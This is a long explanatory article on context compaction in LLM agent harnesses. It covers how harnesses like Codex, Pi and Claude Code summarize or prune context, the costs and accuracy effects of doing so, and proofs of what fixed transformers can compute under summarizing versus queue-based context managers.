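# Is a language model that compacts its own context still a next-token predictor?

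## Next-token prediction, harnesses and compaction

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and Codex combine such models with ordinary software. The software assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output and calls it again with the results, sometimes for hours on a single task. When the accumulated text grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which the model usually writes, and the work continues.

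People often describe language models as next-token predictors or, more contentiously, as "just" next-token predictors. The description fits a single step of the model well enough. Whether it also fits a system that periodically rewrites its own input depends on which of several meanings of "next-token predictor" one uses.

### From probabilities to text

A token is a word or part of one: Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". The vocabulary, the set of all tokens, stays fixed from before training onward. Liu writes the model as a function

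$$p_\theta : \mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{V}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}}$ is the set of finite token sequences, $\Delta(\mathcal{V})$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, $\theta$ no longer changes. The same tokens going in therefore give the same probabilities coming out, up to small numerical noise.

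Picking a token is a separate step from computing the probabilities. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026), a paper on the computing power of such systems, distinguishes three parts: the fixed network, a decoding rule that uses the network's probabilities to pick one token, and a context manager that determines what the network receives at each step. The decoding rule can pick the most likely token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

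One token is not much of an answer, so generation repeats the step. The chosen token goes onto the end of the input, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, express this with the chain rule of probability. For an input $s_1 \dots s_n$, a continuation of $k$ tokens has probability

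$$p(s_{n+1} \dots s_{n+k} \mid s_1 \dots s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(s_{n+i} \mid s_1 \dots s_{n+i-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.6 after "Paris". The probability of the two-token continuation is their product, 0.54. The model keeps generating tokens until it produces a special stop token or the sequence fills the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take in on one call. Both input and output count toward this limit because each generated token becomes input to the next step.

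A language model's output becomes its input even without other software, so "the model alone" is ambiguous. It could mean a single pass through the network, which produces one probability distribution over the next token and no text. It could also mean the generation of a whole text, which may take thousands of passes, each with everything written so far available to it. The difference matters in practice for reasoning models, which Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes as language models trained or prompted to write out intermediate steps before the answer. Those steps help only because later passes take them as input.

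Here "bare model" means the trained network plus ordinary token-by-token generation in one context window, without tools, memory or compaction. If the baseline were a single forward pass, we would wrongly attribute the feedback loop in plain generation to the surrounding software.

### Base models and further training

A *bare* model is one without surrounding software, whereas a *base* model is one trained so far only to predict text. A base model's behavior can seem odd to anyone used to chatbots. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on training language models, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in lists. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper about testing base models for reasoning, describes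 a subtler case. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, so a base model may complete an exercise with a wrong answer and an explanation of the error, which is a good continuation by the standard of its training.

Developers then train the model further, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss of the earlier stage. But according to Chan and colleagues, special markers now separate the instruction from the response in each example, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. Preference tuning, which often follows, uses pairs of responses to the same instruction and raises the log-probability of the better one relative to that of the worse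 one.

Reinforcement learning departs further from imitation. The model generates its own attempts, something scores them (a program that runs a test suite, for instance), and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. With $x$ for the instruction and $y$ for the response, the two aims are

$$\text{fine-tuning: maximize } \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \qquad \text{reinforcement: maximize } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)].$$

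In the left-hand expression, $y$ is a supplied response and $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$. In the right-hand expression, the model generates $y$, and $R$ is the score.

Neither kind of training changes the form of the function, which still maps tokens to a distribution over the next token. Chan and colleagues say that a further-trained model is "still mechanically performing next-token prediction", although what counts as a likely continuation now also depends on correctness and helpfulness. "Next-token predictor" can therefore describe either a model's inputs and outputs or the aim of its training. Both descriptions fit a base model. Nearly all the models inside today's agents have had further training, so the first description can fit them without the second, even without compaction.

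### Tool calls, harnesses and agents

A bare model can write a command but cannot run it, keep a record from one conversation to the next, or look up this morning's news. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) assigns these jobs to the harness, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools and calls it again. Some engineers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing. Even an ordinary chat window needs a small harness, a loop that stores the earlier messages and sends them back to the model with each new one.

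Most of what an agent does beyond chatting goes through tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the model this request along with general instructions and a description of each available tool. The model generates structured text that names the shell tool and a command for printing the README. The harness recognizes the format, runs the command, adds the file's contents to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model generates a message with no tool call, which the harness shows to the user. One request can set off hundreds of such calls. In each, the network only produces tokens, and other software opens the files.

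The usual shorthand for the arrangement, "agent = model + harness", dates from early 2026. On 5 February the programmer Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, tentatively used the name "harness engineering" for the habit of changing an agent's instructions and tools after each mistake so that the mistake cannot recur. On 10 March Trivedy, who works at the agent-software company LangChain, published the formula with the slogan "If you're not the model, you're the harness." Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, credit him with popularizing the formula. By June it had reached surveys. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as the pair $\langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$ of model and harness. They argue that the model alone is not the agent because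 it does not determine what it can observe, which actions it may take or where long-term state is kept.

As a definition the formula is loose. Liu compares it to Newton's $F = ma$: it relates two undefined terms and is useful anyway, because it splits the work of improving a system into changing $\theta$ and changing everything else. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, tries to supply the missing definition with four conditions. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools; manage what enters and leaves the context; and include at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience. A plain chat loop fails that test, while Trivedy counts it as a harness. The broader usage is the more convenient one here, since compaction can happen in a chat program as well as in a coding agent. (Benchmarks have "harnesses" too, but those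 wrap a finished agent in order to test it.)

The boundary between model and harness is also somewhat unclear. Taken literally, Trivedy's slogan makes even the routine that samples each token part of the harness, because that routine is code and not part of the network. If the bare model is the baseline, ordinary generation counts as part of the model, and the harness is whatever goes beyond it.

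Tool results, file contents and the model's own output accumulate in the context, and a long task can fill even a large window, such as the 1,000,000 tokens of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Models also tend to reason worse as their input grows, an effect engineers call context rot, so performance can suffer well before the window is full. Compaction replaces the long context with a shorter one, usually a summary written by the same model, and later calls work from the replacement. Agents that run for hours, like those examined in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), may compact their context many times in one task.

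### Four meanings of "a different kind of system"

Someone who says that a compacting agent is a different kind of system from a language model could have any of these questions in mind:

- Does each call still return the model's own next-token probabilities?
- Can the combination compute things that the bare model cannot?
- Does the combination behave differently over a long run?
- Did its developers train the model for a different objective?

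Inspecting the software can show whether a harness changes the function $p_\theta$ that gives the next-token probabilities in a single call. A harness that only selects the context leaves this function unchanged, but one that blocks certain tokens before sampling or sends some calls to another model changes it.

A system's computing power is the range of problems it could solve in principle, on inputs of any length, and it has to be established by proof. The answer can depend on exactly what we assume the system stores between calls and how it reads that back. Cui and colleagues argue that the context manager largely determines a system's computing power. A high score on a programming benchmark is not evidence of computing power in this sense, because every benchmark task has a fixed size.

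Determining how a system behaves over a long run requires experiments, because two systems with identical computing power may still act differently. For example, one may still follow an instruction from the start of the session after ten summaries, while the other may not.

Many developers add a harness to a finished model without changing its parameters. But Trivedy reports that the makers of Claude Code and Codex also run their harnesses during post-training, so those models have learned partly from what happens inside the harness.

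The answers need not match. If the same parameters run with and without compaction, any change in behavior comes from the harness, because the training history is the same. A new training objective also does not guarantee new abilities. When Verma trained small models with reinforcement learning, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The training had mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

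### What to compare a compacting agent with

Besides compaction, a compacting agent has a loop, tools, input from outside the model and often files on disk, all of which a bare model lacks. If the agent can do something the bare model cannot, compaction may not be the reason. A tool that runs Python programs, for example, gives the agent a whole computer. To find out what compaction contributes, we have to remove it and keep everything else. This leaves an append-only loop, which adds each output and tool result to the context and deletes nothing.

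The append-only loop also stays close to ordinary generation, in a way that the chain rule makes exact. Let a harness without tools send the context $c$, receive the output $y_1$, and call the model again on $c\,y_1$ to get $y_2$. Then

$$p(y_1 \mid c)\; p(y_2 \mid c\,y_1) = p(y_1 y_2 \mid c),$$

which is the probability of the same text in one uninterrupted generation. Leaving aside the markers that separate messages, splitting the work into calls has changed nothing, so long as everything fits in the window. Now add a tool whose result is $o_1$. The next output comes from $p(\,\cdot \mid c\,y_1 o_1)$. Something from outside has entered the text, but all that came before is still there.

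Compaction breaks this pattern. The model first generates a summary $s$ from $c\,y_1 o_1$ plus an instruction to summarize, then generates its next output from $p(\,\cdot \mid s)$. If the harness carries over only the summary, any two histories that lead to the same $s$ have the same effect on the model's later probabilities. In an append-only loop, two different histories stay different throughout the run.

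Such loops exist in practice. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines in the corpus of Barbaste and colleagues, keeps its whole history. Codex does the same between compactions, and Bolin points out that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. Codex works this way to lower cost, because the provider can reuse its earlier computation only where the beginning of the prompt has not changed. If the user switches to another working directory mid-session, Codex appends a message about the switch and leaves the earlier message unchanged. Despite its name, the "appending-style" manager in Cui and colleagues is a sliding window that drops a token from the front for every token it adds at the end.

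The comparison is limited because an append-only loop must stop when the window is full, which is when compaction becomes unavoidable. Experimenters can partly get around this by compacting early. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* triggers compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens in models with million-token windows, which leaves a wide range of run lengths that would also have fitted uncompacted. Even in that range, the append-only loop is an imperfect standard, because its exposure to context rot grows with its context. A summary that discards some of the record could leave the agent either worse or better off than the full text would.

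## How a harness compacts a context, step by step

Compaction happens inside the loop that a harness runs around the model. Tirmazi and colleagues write this loop out as a short algorithm, using Codex as their reference, and report that Claude Code, OpenCode and Gemini CLI share the design. The harness holds a state, which is the working text it carries from one model call to the next, and does the following:

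1. Start the state with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the descriptions of the tools.
2. Wait for a message from the user and add it to the state.
3. If the state is too large for the context window, compact it.
4. Call the model on the state. The output is a response, possibly with tool calls.
5. Add the response to the state.
6. If there are tool calls, run them, add their results and go back to step 3.
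7. If there are none, show the response to the user and go back to step 2.

Everything except step 4 is ordinary code, although step 3 usually makes a model call of its own when there is something to compact.

Because step 3 comes before every model call, compaction can happen in the middle of a task, with no new message from the user. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, a user asks Codex to fix a TypeError in main.py. The first model call produces a command that prints the file. The second locates the fault on line 42 and produces a patch, and the third runs the tests. The test output is so long that the state no longer fits. The harness must then compact a state containing the request, the patch and the test failures before the model has generated any tokens about those failures. If the compacted state omits the failures, later calls can't use them to repair the patch unless the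 agent runs the tests again.

### The summary becomes the state

After step 3, the compacted text is the state. Many harnesses keep the full transcript on disk, but they don't send it to the model again. Write $C$ for the compaction procedure, $S_0$ for the initial state and $N_k$ for the text that accumulates before the $k$-th compaction. Then

$$S_1 = C(S_0 N_1), \qquad S_2 = C(S_1 N_2) = C\big(C(S_0 N_1)\,N_2\big),$$

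and so on. A detail from $N_1$ has to survive every later application of $C$ to stay in the context. Codex shows its users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

A harness that instead summarized the whole transcript afresh for every user query would be unusable. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost of one such summary for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary. At Claude Fable 5's prices of \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens, reading the history costs \$8 and writing the summary costs \$5, for a total of \$13. The writing alone takes about 26 minutes at about 65 output tokens per second.

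The summary in this example is much longer than those models usually write. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 3,000 tokens when four open-weight models summarized inputs of 98,304 tokens. Writing a 3,000-token summary of the same 800,000-token history would cost 15 cents and take about 46 seconds. Providers also charge less for input they have recently processed. With a 90 percent discount on that input, the whole call would cost about 95 cents. That is still expensive before each of several hundred model calls, but it could be affordable if the harness returned to the transcript only when it had to compact.

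The context window is the harder obstacle to that scheme. If a harness compacts only when the window is nearly full, the transcript is about as long as the window at the first compaction and longer than the window by the second, so it no longer fits in a single call. The harness would then have to summarize the transcript in pieces and combine the results, which takes more computation as the session grows.

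### A session in numbers

Pi is an open-source coding agent made by the company Earendil. According to Earendil's *Compaction Reference*, Pi compacts by default when

$$\text{context} > \text{window} - 16{,}384 \text{ tokens},$$

and keeps roughly the latest 20,000 tokens of the session word for word. With a window of 200,000 tokens, compaction therefore starts above 183,616. The table follows a session through two compactions, assuming 5,000 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions and summaries of 3,000 tokens, about the average that Cim and colleagues measured for their longest inputs.

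| Moment | System prompt and tools | Summary | Messages, word for word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first compaction | 5,000 | none | 180,000 | 185,000 |
| After the first compaction | 5,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Before the second compaction | 5,000 | 3,000 | 177,000 | 185,000 |
| After the second compaction | 5,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 28,000 |

A tool result takes the context to 185,000 tokens. Pi counts backwards from the newest message until it has about 20,000 tokens and cuts there, without separating any tool result from its call. Before sending the 160,000 tokens of earlier messages to the summarizer, Pi's code shortens every tool result to 2,000 characters and removes the model's reasoning blocks. If the one important line in a test log is at character 5,000, the model writes the summary without it.

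The first compaction shrinks the context by 85 percent, somewhat more than usual. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a study of compaction policies, cites a trace of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median reduction was 72.8 percent.

At the second compaction, the summarizer receives the old summary and 157,000 tokens of messages. These messages include the 20,000 tokens that Pi kept at the first compaction, which have not been summarized before. The original 160,000 tokens are represented only by the old summary, which the model now rewrites.

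Compaction doesn't change the text of the retained messages. But a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, computes its intermediate results for each token from all the tokens before it. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains that the provider can't reuse its stored results for the retained messages, because a summary has replaced the full history that came before them. The model therefore has to process the same 20,000 tokens again, and they can lead to different predictions.

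### When harnesses compact and what they keep

Pi's numbers are defaults, and other harnesses use different ones. According to the survey by Satish and colleagues, Gemini CLI compacts when the context fills half the window, replacing the oldest 70 percent of the history and keeping the rest. Codex compacts at 90 percent unless the user sets another limit. OpenHands counts events instead of tokens by default. After 80 events, it replaces the older half with a summary but keeps the first few events. Claude Code compacts at about 97 percent of a million-token window and keeps none of the conversation word for word.

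Claude Code gives the model other material along with the summary. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* described the harness as adding the five most recently accessed files. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, includes a simulated session in which the harness reloads the system prompt, the names of available tools, saved notes and the user's CLAUDE.md files, which hold project instructions. The simulation's figures add up to 22,225 tokens before compaction and 9,125 after, of which the summary is only 1,725. The harness adds the other 7,400 without any new output from the model. In a longer session the summary would presumably take up a larger share, but code would still determine a good part of what the model receives.

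Compacting early slows the agent down, because it usually has to wait for the summary. Cim and colleagues tested this with a question-answering agent on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. When compaction was triggered at 16,000 tokens, the agent compacted 15 times and spent 62 percent of the run doing so. At 96,000 tokens, it compacted twice and spent 14.5 percent. To shorten the wait, they propose having code split the history into blocks, which the model summarizes in parallel, and then join the results. The number of blocks then largely determines the length of the combined summary.

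### How the summary is written

In self-summarization, the model that does the task also writes the summary. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the OpenCode harness by default adds a message to the existing conversation asking the agent to summarize its work so far. It then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Pi makes a separate request in which it replaces the usual system prompt with one that describes the model as a "context summarization assistant" and converts the conversation into a plain transcript with a label for each speaker. Earendil says that without the labels, the model might treat the text as a conversation to continue. This is a sensible precaution with a next-token predictor, since the most likely text to follow a conversation is more conversation.

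The request specifies headings for the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. The model writes the text under these headings, which makes up most of the summary. Pi's code then adds lists of the files the agent has read and changed, which it compiles from the tool calls and carries over from one compaction to the next.

Unlike the output of other calls, the summary replaces the history instead of following it. The summary is usually sampled at random, so the same history can produce quite different states. Cim and colleagues had each of four models summarize the same text ten times. With inputs of about 96,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the summary's length ranged from 43 percent of the mean for one model to 172 percent for another. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one hardly changed the length,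 and summaries grew only threefold while inputs grew 48-fold. The models had between 8 and 120 billion parameters and were summarizing encyclopedia passages and long dialogues, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest coding agents, but there will be some randomness wherever the harness samples its summaries.

A harness can also give the job to a different model, often a smaller and cheaper one. Docker offers this as a setting in its agent software, and Pi's extensions allow it too. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the working model, $\phi$ those of the summarizer, $h$ the history in the form the summarizer receives it and $q$ the instruction to summarize. Then

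$$s \sim p_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h\,q), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the summary and $y$ is the working model's next output. Each step is still next-token prediction, but by two different predictors. The working model continues from an account of its own actions that another network wrote.

### Context rot

Context rot, the gradual decline in a model's performance as its input grows, is a reason for a harness to compact before it runs out of room. Anthropic attributes the decline partly to the transformer's design, which relates every token to every other. This makes $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens, so doubling the length of a context quadruples the number of pairs. Models have also had less training on long sequences than on short ones.

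Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, stress the context's content as well as its length. Over a long task, the context fills up with abandoned attempts, such as a search that found nothing useful or a proof that split into the wrong cases. These attempts tend to influence later output. A model that can solve a problem from a clean start often fails when its own flawed reasoning is in the context. On this account, a summary can help by leaving out the abandoned attempts, even when the context has plenty of room.

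Context rot also affects the summary, because the model reads the context at its longest when it summarizes. Cim and colleagues compared the meanings of their repeated summaries using cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two texts have the same representation. The average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.83, depending on the model, for inputs of about 4,000 tokens, and between 0.47 and 0.62 for inputs of about 96,000. Summaries are therefore least consistent when a harness waits until the context is nearly full to compact it.

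Yet compacting very early can do more harm than the context rot it prevents. Satish and colleagues had a Qwen model repair software bugs while summarizing its entire history at each compaction. When they raised the compaction trigger from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, both far below the model's window, the share of successful attempts rose from 50.7 to 62.7 percent. The test covered only 25 tasks, with three attempts at each, but the agent seems to have lost more from the extra summaries at these lengths than it gained from shorter contexts.

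### Deleting by rule

Some forms of compaction don't use a model. The mildest is clearing old tool results, which Anthropic considers one of the safest forms because an agent seldom needs the raw output of a much earlier call. In the version that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tests in OpenCode, the harness works backwards through the messages, keeping the last exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. It replaces older output with a short placeholder, but only if that would free at least 20,000 tokens. The name and arguments of each call stay, so the context still shows, for example, that the agent opened main.py, but no longer contains the file.

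A cruder rule drops the oldest messages altogether. The oldest message is usually the user's request, and Atlassian's *Agent Context Pruning* warns that deleting blindly from the start can remove the reason the session exists. Atlassian prefers rules that account for a session's structure, where much of the bulk is search results, repeated views of the same file and oversized command output in the middle. Satish and colleagues study a version of the oldest-first rule that protects the system prompt and the task, and deletes only from what comes after them.

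Apart from the placeholders, either rule leaves only text that was already in the old context. A summary can contain sentences that appeared nowhere in the history, and some of them may be false, so Satish and colleagues instruct the model in one of their prompts not to speculate or add information. But a summary can also condense forty failed attempts into one line saying that the approach doesn't work, which a rule that only deletes can't do.

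Many harnesses combine the two. Claude Code clears tool output first and summarizes if that isn't enough. When a harness does this, its code partly determines what the model has available to summarize.

### Making the timing depend on the model

In all of these designs, compaction starts either when the user asks for it or when a count, usually of tokens, reaches a set limit. The limit doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. Li and colleagues give the example of a search question whose answer, the Medusa mushroom, depended on four facts. A harness with a fixed schedule compacted the context in the middle of the agent's reasoning. The summary left out facts that the agent had already verified, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom".

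Their alternative, SelfCompact, makes the timing depend on the model's output. At regular intervals, the harness adds a list of criteria to the context and calls the model, which answers COMPRESS or CONTINUE. The criteria favor compaction when the agent has finished a subtask and discourage it in the middle of a derivation or when the agent is stuck. For each criterion, the model must quote evidence from the transcript. After CONTINUE, the harness removes the criteria and the answer from the context, and the agent continues its work. After COMPRESS, the harness asks the same model for a summary and rebuilds the context from the original prompt and that summary.

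The model supplies a one-word verdict and the text of the summary. A verdict of COMPRESS works much like a tool call. The authors wrote the criteria, and code determines when to ask the model, protects the original prompt and deletes text from the context.

Li and colleagues tested SelfCompact on seven open-weight models, four on competition mathematics and three on web search. For one of the search models, GLM-4.7-Flash, average accuracy was 36.6 percent without compaction, 41.5 percent with summaries on a fixed trigger and 46.4 percent with SelfCompact. When they removed SelfCompact's short set of instructions about when to summarize and let the model summarize whenever it chose to, accuracy was 41.0 percent, no better than the fixed trigger. On this evidence, letting the model choose the timing isn't enough, and the improvement came from the instructions.

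SelfCompact's largest gain in mathematics, 18.1 percentage points, is relative to a run without compaction that used about 16,000 tokens per problem. SelfCompact used about 93,000, so much of the gain could come from the extra tokens. On the same test, it gained 7.4 points over fixed-interval summaries that used a similar number of tokens. The reported savings of 30 to 70 percent in search are also relative to no compaction, but for two of the three search models, SelfCompact cost more per question than fixed-interval summaries did.

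The timing of compaction could probably be improved further. When one of the mathematics models summarized on a fixed schedule, its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Li and colleagues calculate that skipping compaction whenever the current answer was already correct would have raised accuracy from 41.4 to 52.9 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for SelfCompact. A real harness couldn't follow that rule because it would need the correct answer in advance. They also note that they tested no frontier models, which may be able to detect when their context is hindering them without a list of criteria.

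## What a model can compute with different context managers

Computer scientists compare a compacting agent with a few standard machines to find out whether it can solve problems that the bare model can't. Each machine takes a string of symbols as input and, in the simplest case, answers yes or no. The strings that get a yes form a set called a language. One kind of machine is more powerful than another if it can decide more languages correctly, for inputs of every length and regardless of speed.

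### Three standard machines

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table of rules. It reads its input once, from left to right, and uses the table to look up its next state from its current state and the symbol it just read. The state it ends in determines the answer. Two states are enough to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, however long the string is. No finite automaton can check whether a string contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, because the difference between the two counts can outgrow any fixed number of states. The languages that finite automata can decide are called the regular languages.

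A Turing machine also has a finite table of rules, but it works on a tape, an unlimited row of cells that hold one symbol each. At every step it reads one cell, rewrites it and moves one cell to the left or right. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that any computer can. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate every other Turing machine from a description on the tape. A system that can simulate every Turing machine is called Turing-complete.

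A linear-space machine lies between the two. It is a Turing machine whose tape length is limited to a fixed multiple of the input's length. It can compare the number of 0s and 1s in the input by going back and forth and crossing them off in pairs, but it can't add more tape when a computation needs it.

### A fixed model, a decoding rule and a context manager

Cui and colleagues write the transformer, the decoding rule and the context manager as a triple $(T, D, C)$. $T$ has fixed parameters, fixed numerical precision and a window of $N$ tokens, and $C$ keeps a string $r$ between steps. The string starts out as the input and may be much longer than the window. At step $t$, the system computes

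$$w^{(t)} = C_w\big(r^{(t)}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = D\big(T(w^{(t)})\big), \qquad r^{(t+1)} = C_r\big(\hat{x}_{t+1}, r^{(t)}\big).$$

The context manager $C$ picks the text $w$ for the window, the model $T$ and the decoding rule $D$ produce one token from $w$, and $C$ uses that token to update the string. $T$ appears only in the middle expression, where it does ordinary next-token prediction. If two systems have the same $T$ and $D$, any difference in what they can compute must therefore come from $C$.

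A deployed model has one window size and one numerical precision, so the question is what a single fixed system can compute. Many published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete don't answer it, because they let the window or the precision grow with the input. Cui and colleagues call this the scaling-family setting, since it involves a different transformer for each input length. They compare it to electronic circuits. For any problem that a computer can solve in a known time, there is a circuit for 100-bit inputs and a larger one for 101-bit inputs, but no single circuit takes inputs of every length.

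In this setting, an append-only loop stops after $N$ tokens, so it can handle only the finitely many inputs shorter than that. Each of the context managers below continues past $N$ tokens.

### Compaction by summary alone

The summarizing manager feeds the input into the window piece by piece and compacts whenever the window is full. After the last piece, the model generates tokens as usual, with further compactions if needed.

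Cui and colleagues prove that a finite automaton can do everything this system can. They simulate the system with a machine that reads its input only once. The machine needs enough storage for the window, which holds at most $N$ tokens, and scratch space to compute one step of the transformer. Both amounts depend on the model but not on the length of the input. A machine with constant storage has finitely many configurations, which can serve as the states of a finite automaton, so the system can decide only regular languages. The result also holds for a decoding rule that can choose among several tokens, because nondeterministic machines with constant storage decide the same languages as deterministic ones.

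They prove only this upper limit, but the other direction looks straightforward, because one can build a model whose summary is the name of the automaton's current state. To check for an even number of 1s, for instance, a summary that reads "even so far" or "odd so far" is enough for a string of any length. So a summary lets a model recognize languages with infinitely many strings, whereas the same model in an append-only loop can handle only a finite set of inputs.

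The system cannot decide string equality, which means reading an input of the form $x\#y$ and determining whether $x$ and $y$ are the same. Suppose the window is so small that it can have only 1,024 different contents after the system has read $x$ and the separator. There are 2,048 binary strings of length eleven, so at least two different strings, $a$ and $b$, must leave the same contents in the window. If the rest of the input is $a$, the system gives the same answer for $a\#a$ and $b\#a$, because it is in the same state and has the same text left to read. One of those answers must be wrong, since the two strings match only in $a\#a$.

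Better summaries can't prevent this, because the argument doesn't depend on what the summaries contain. A larger window only increases the length at which it becomes unavoidable. If the window's contents can take $M$ forms, at least one error is certain for strings of $L$ binary digits once $2^L > M$. Similar arguments rule out recognizing palindromes and checking the sum of two binary numbers.

### How large the limit is for a real window

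Take a window of 1,000,000 tokens and, for a round number, a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible contents is then about

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000},$$

a number with five million digits. In binary terms this is 16.6 million bits, or about two megabytes. The counting argument guarantees an error only when the two strings are longer than that. Every additional token of window multiplies the number of states by 100,000. Cui and colleagues suggest that this exponential growth offers another perspective on scaling laws, the regularities by which larger models perform better. The languages stay regular, but they can be far more complicated ones.

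The limit is much tighter at the moment of compaction. If a harness carries over only a 3,000-token summary, there are at most about $10^{15{,}000}$ possible summaries, so the summary can carry at most about 50,000 bits, or six kilobytes. Many source files are longer than that, although source code is much more predictable than random bits. How much of a particular history a summary can preserve is a separate problem.

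The counting argument also depends on the system reading its input only once. An agent that can reopen two files can compare them line by line, and its summary needs to contain only the current line number. Twenty digits are enough to number a hundred billion billion lines. An agent with room for only twenty digits is still technically a finite automaton, but nobody will ever give it a file with too many lines to number.

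### A queue of tokens

The appending manager is a sliding window. The model reads the front of the string, and at each step the first token drops out and the new token goes to the far end. If the string is a million tokens longer than the window, a token the model generates enters the window about a million steps later. The string works like a circular queue. A model that always copies the first token in its window would turn $abc$ into $bca$, then $cab$, then $abc$ again.

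No one uses a language model this way. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, admit that the procedure might seem peculiar, because the model is trained to predict the token that follows the window, not one at the far end of a long string. But the procedure makes the system exactly as powerful as a linear-space machine.

One half of the proof shows that a machine with a tape as long as the input can simulate the whole process. Each step deletes one token and adds one, so the string never changes length.

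The other half requires the queue to simulate a machine whose head can move in both directions. Schuurmans and colleagues do this with a window of just two symbols. Each symbol in the queue stands for one cell of the tape, and one symbol has an extra mark showing the head's position. At every step, the model rewrites the first symbol in its window based on both. To move the head left, which takes one trip around the queue, the model copies the mark from the second symbol to the first as the first goes to the back of the queue.

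Moving the head right is much harder, because the model rewrites each symbol when its right-hand neighbor is in the window and never when its left-hand neighbor is. The mark has to reach the neighboring cell by going around the other way. The construction leaves one marker at the original position and sends two others around the queue, one fast and one slow, which the paper compares to the second hand and minute hand of a clock. When the slow marker arrives at the cell to the right of the original position, that cell becomes the new position of the head. For a queue of $n$ symbols, a single move to the right takes

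$$n(n-1)^2 + 3n$$

steps. With 1,000 symbols that is 998,004,000 steps. At the 65 tokens per second of Claude Fable 5, the head would move one cell to the right in just under six months.

Cui and colleagues complete the argument by showing that a one-layer transformer can compute any function from two symbols to one. A fixed transformer with a queue can therefore compute anything that a linear-space machine can. For example, it can test whether two strings are equal by cycling through the queue and crossing off matching symbols on either side of the separator.

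Surprisingly, the summarizing manager is the weaker of the two, even though it uses a language model to choose what to keep and the appending manager only shifts tokens along. The appending manager is stronger because it writes the model's output into a store as long as the input, which the system can rewrite in full as often as it needs to. The summarizing manager puts the output back in the window, so everything outside the window is unread input, which can only shrink.

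### Letting the string grow

The queue differs from a full Turing machine only in that it can't grow. Schuurmans and colleagues remove this limit by letting the model produce up to two tokens for each one the manager deletes. A special symbol marks the end of the tape. When the head reaches it, the model writes a blank cell and a new end symbol, which lengthens the tape by one cell. Because the tape can now grow, the system is Turing-complete.

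"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" shows that an existing model can simulate a universal Turing machine. The machine, $U_{15,2}$, has 15 states and two tape symbols, and was translated into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules produce two symbols. With a single prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly. Each step of any computation uses one of these rules, and the model always picked its most likely token, so checking the rules one by one was enough to prove the result.

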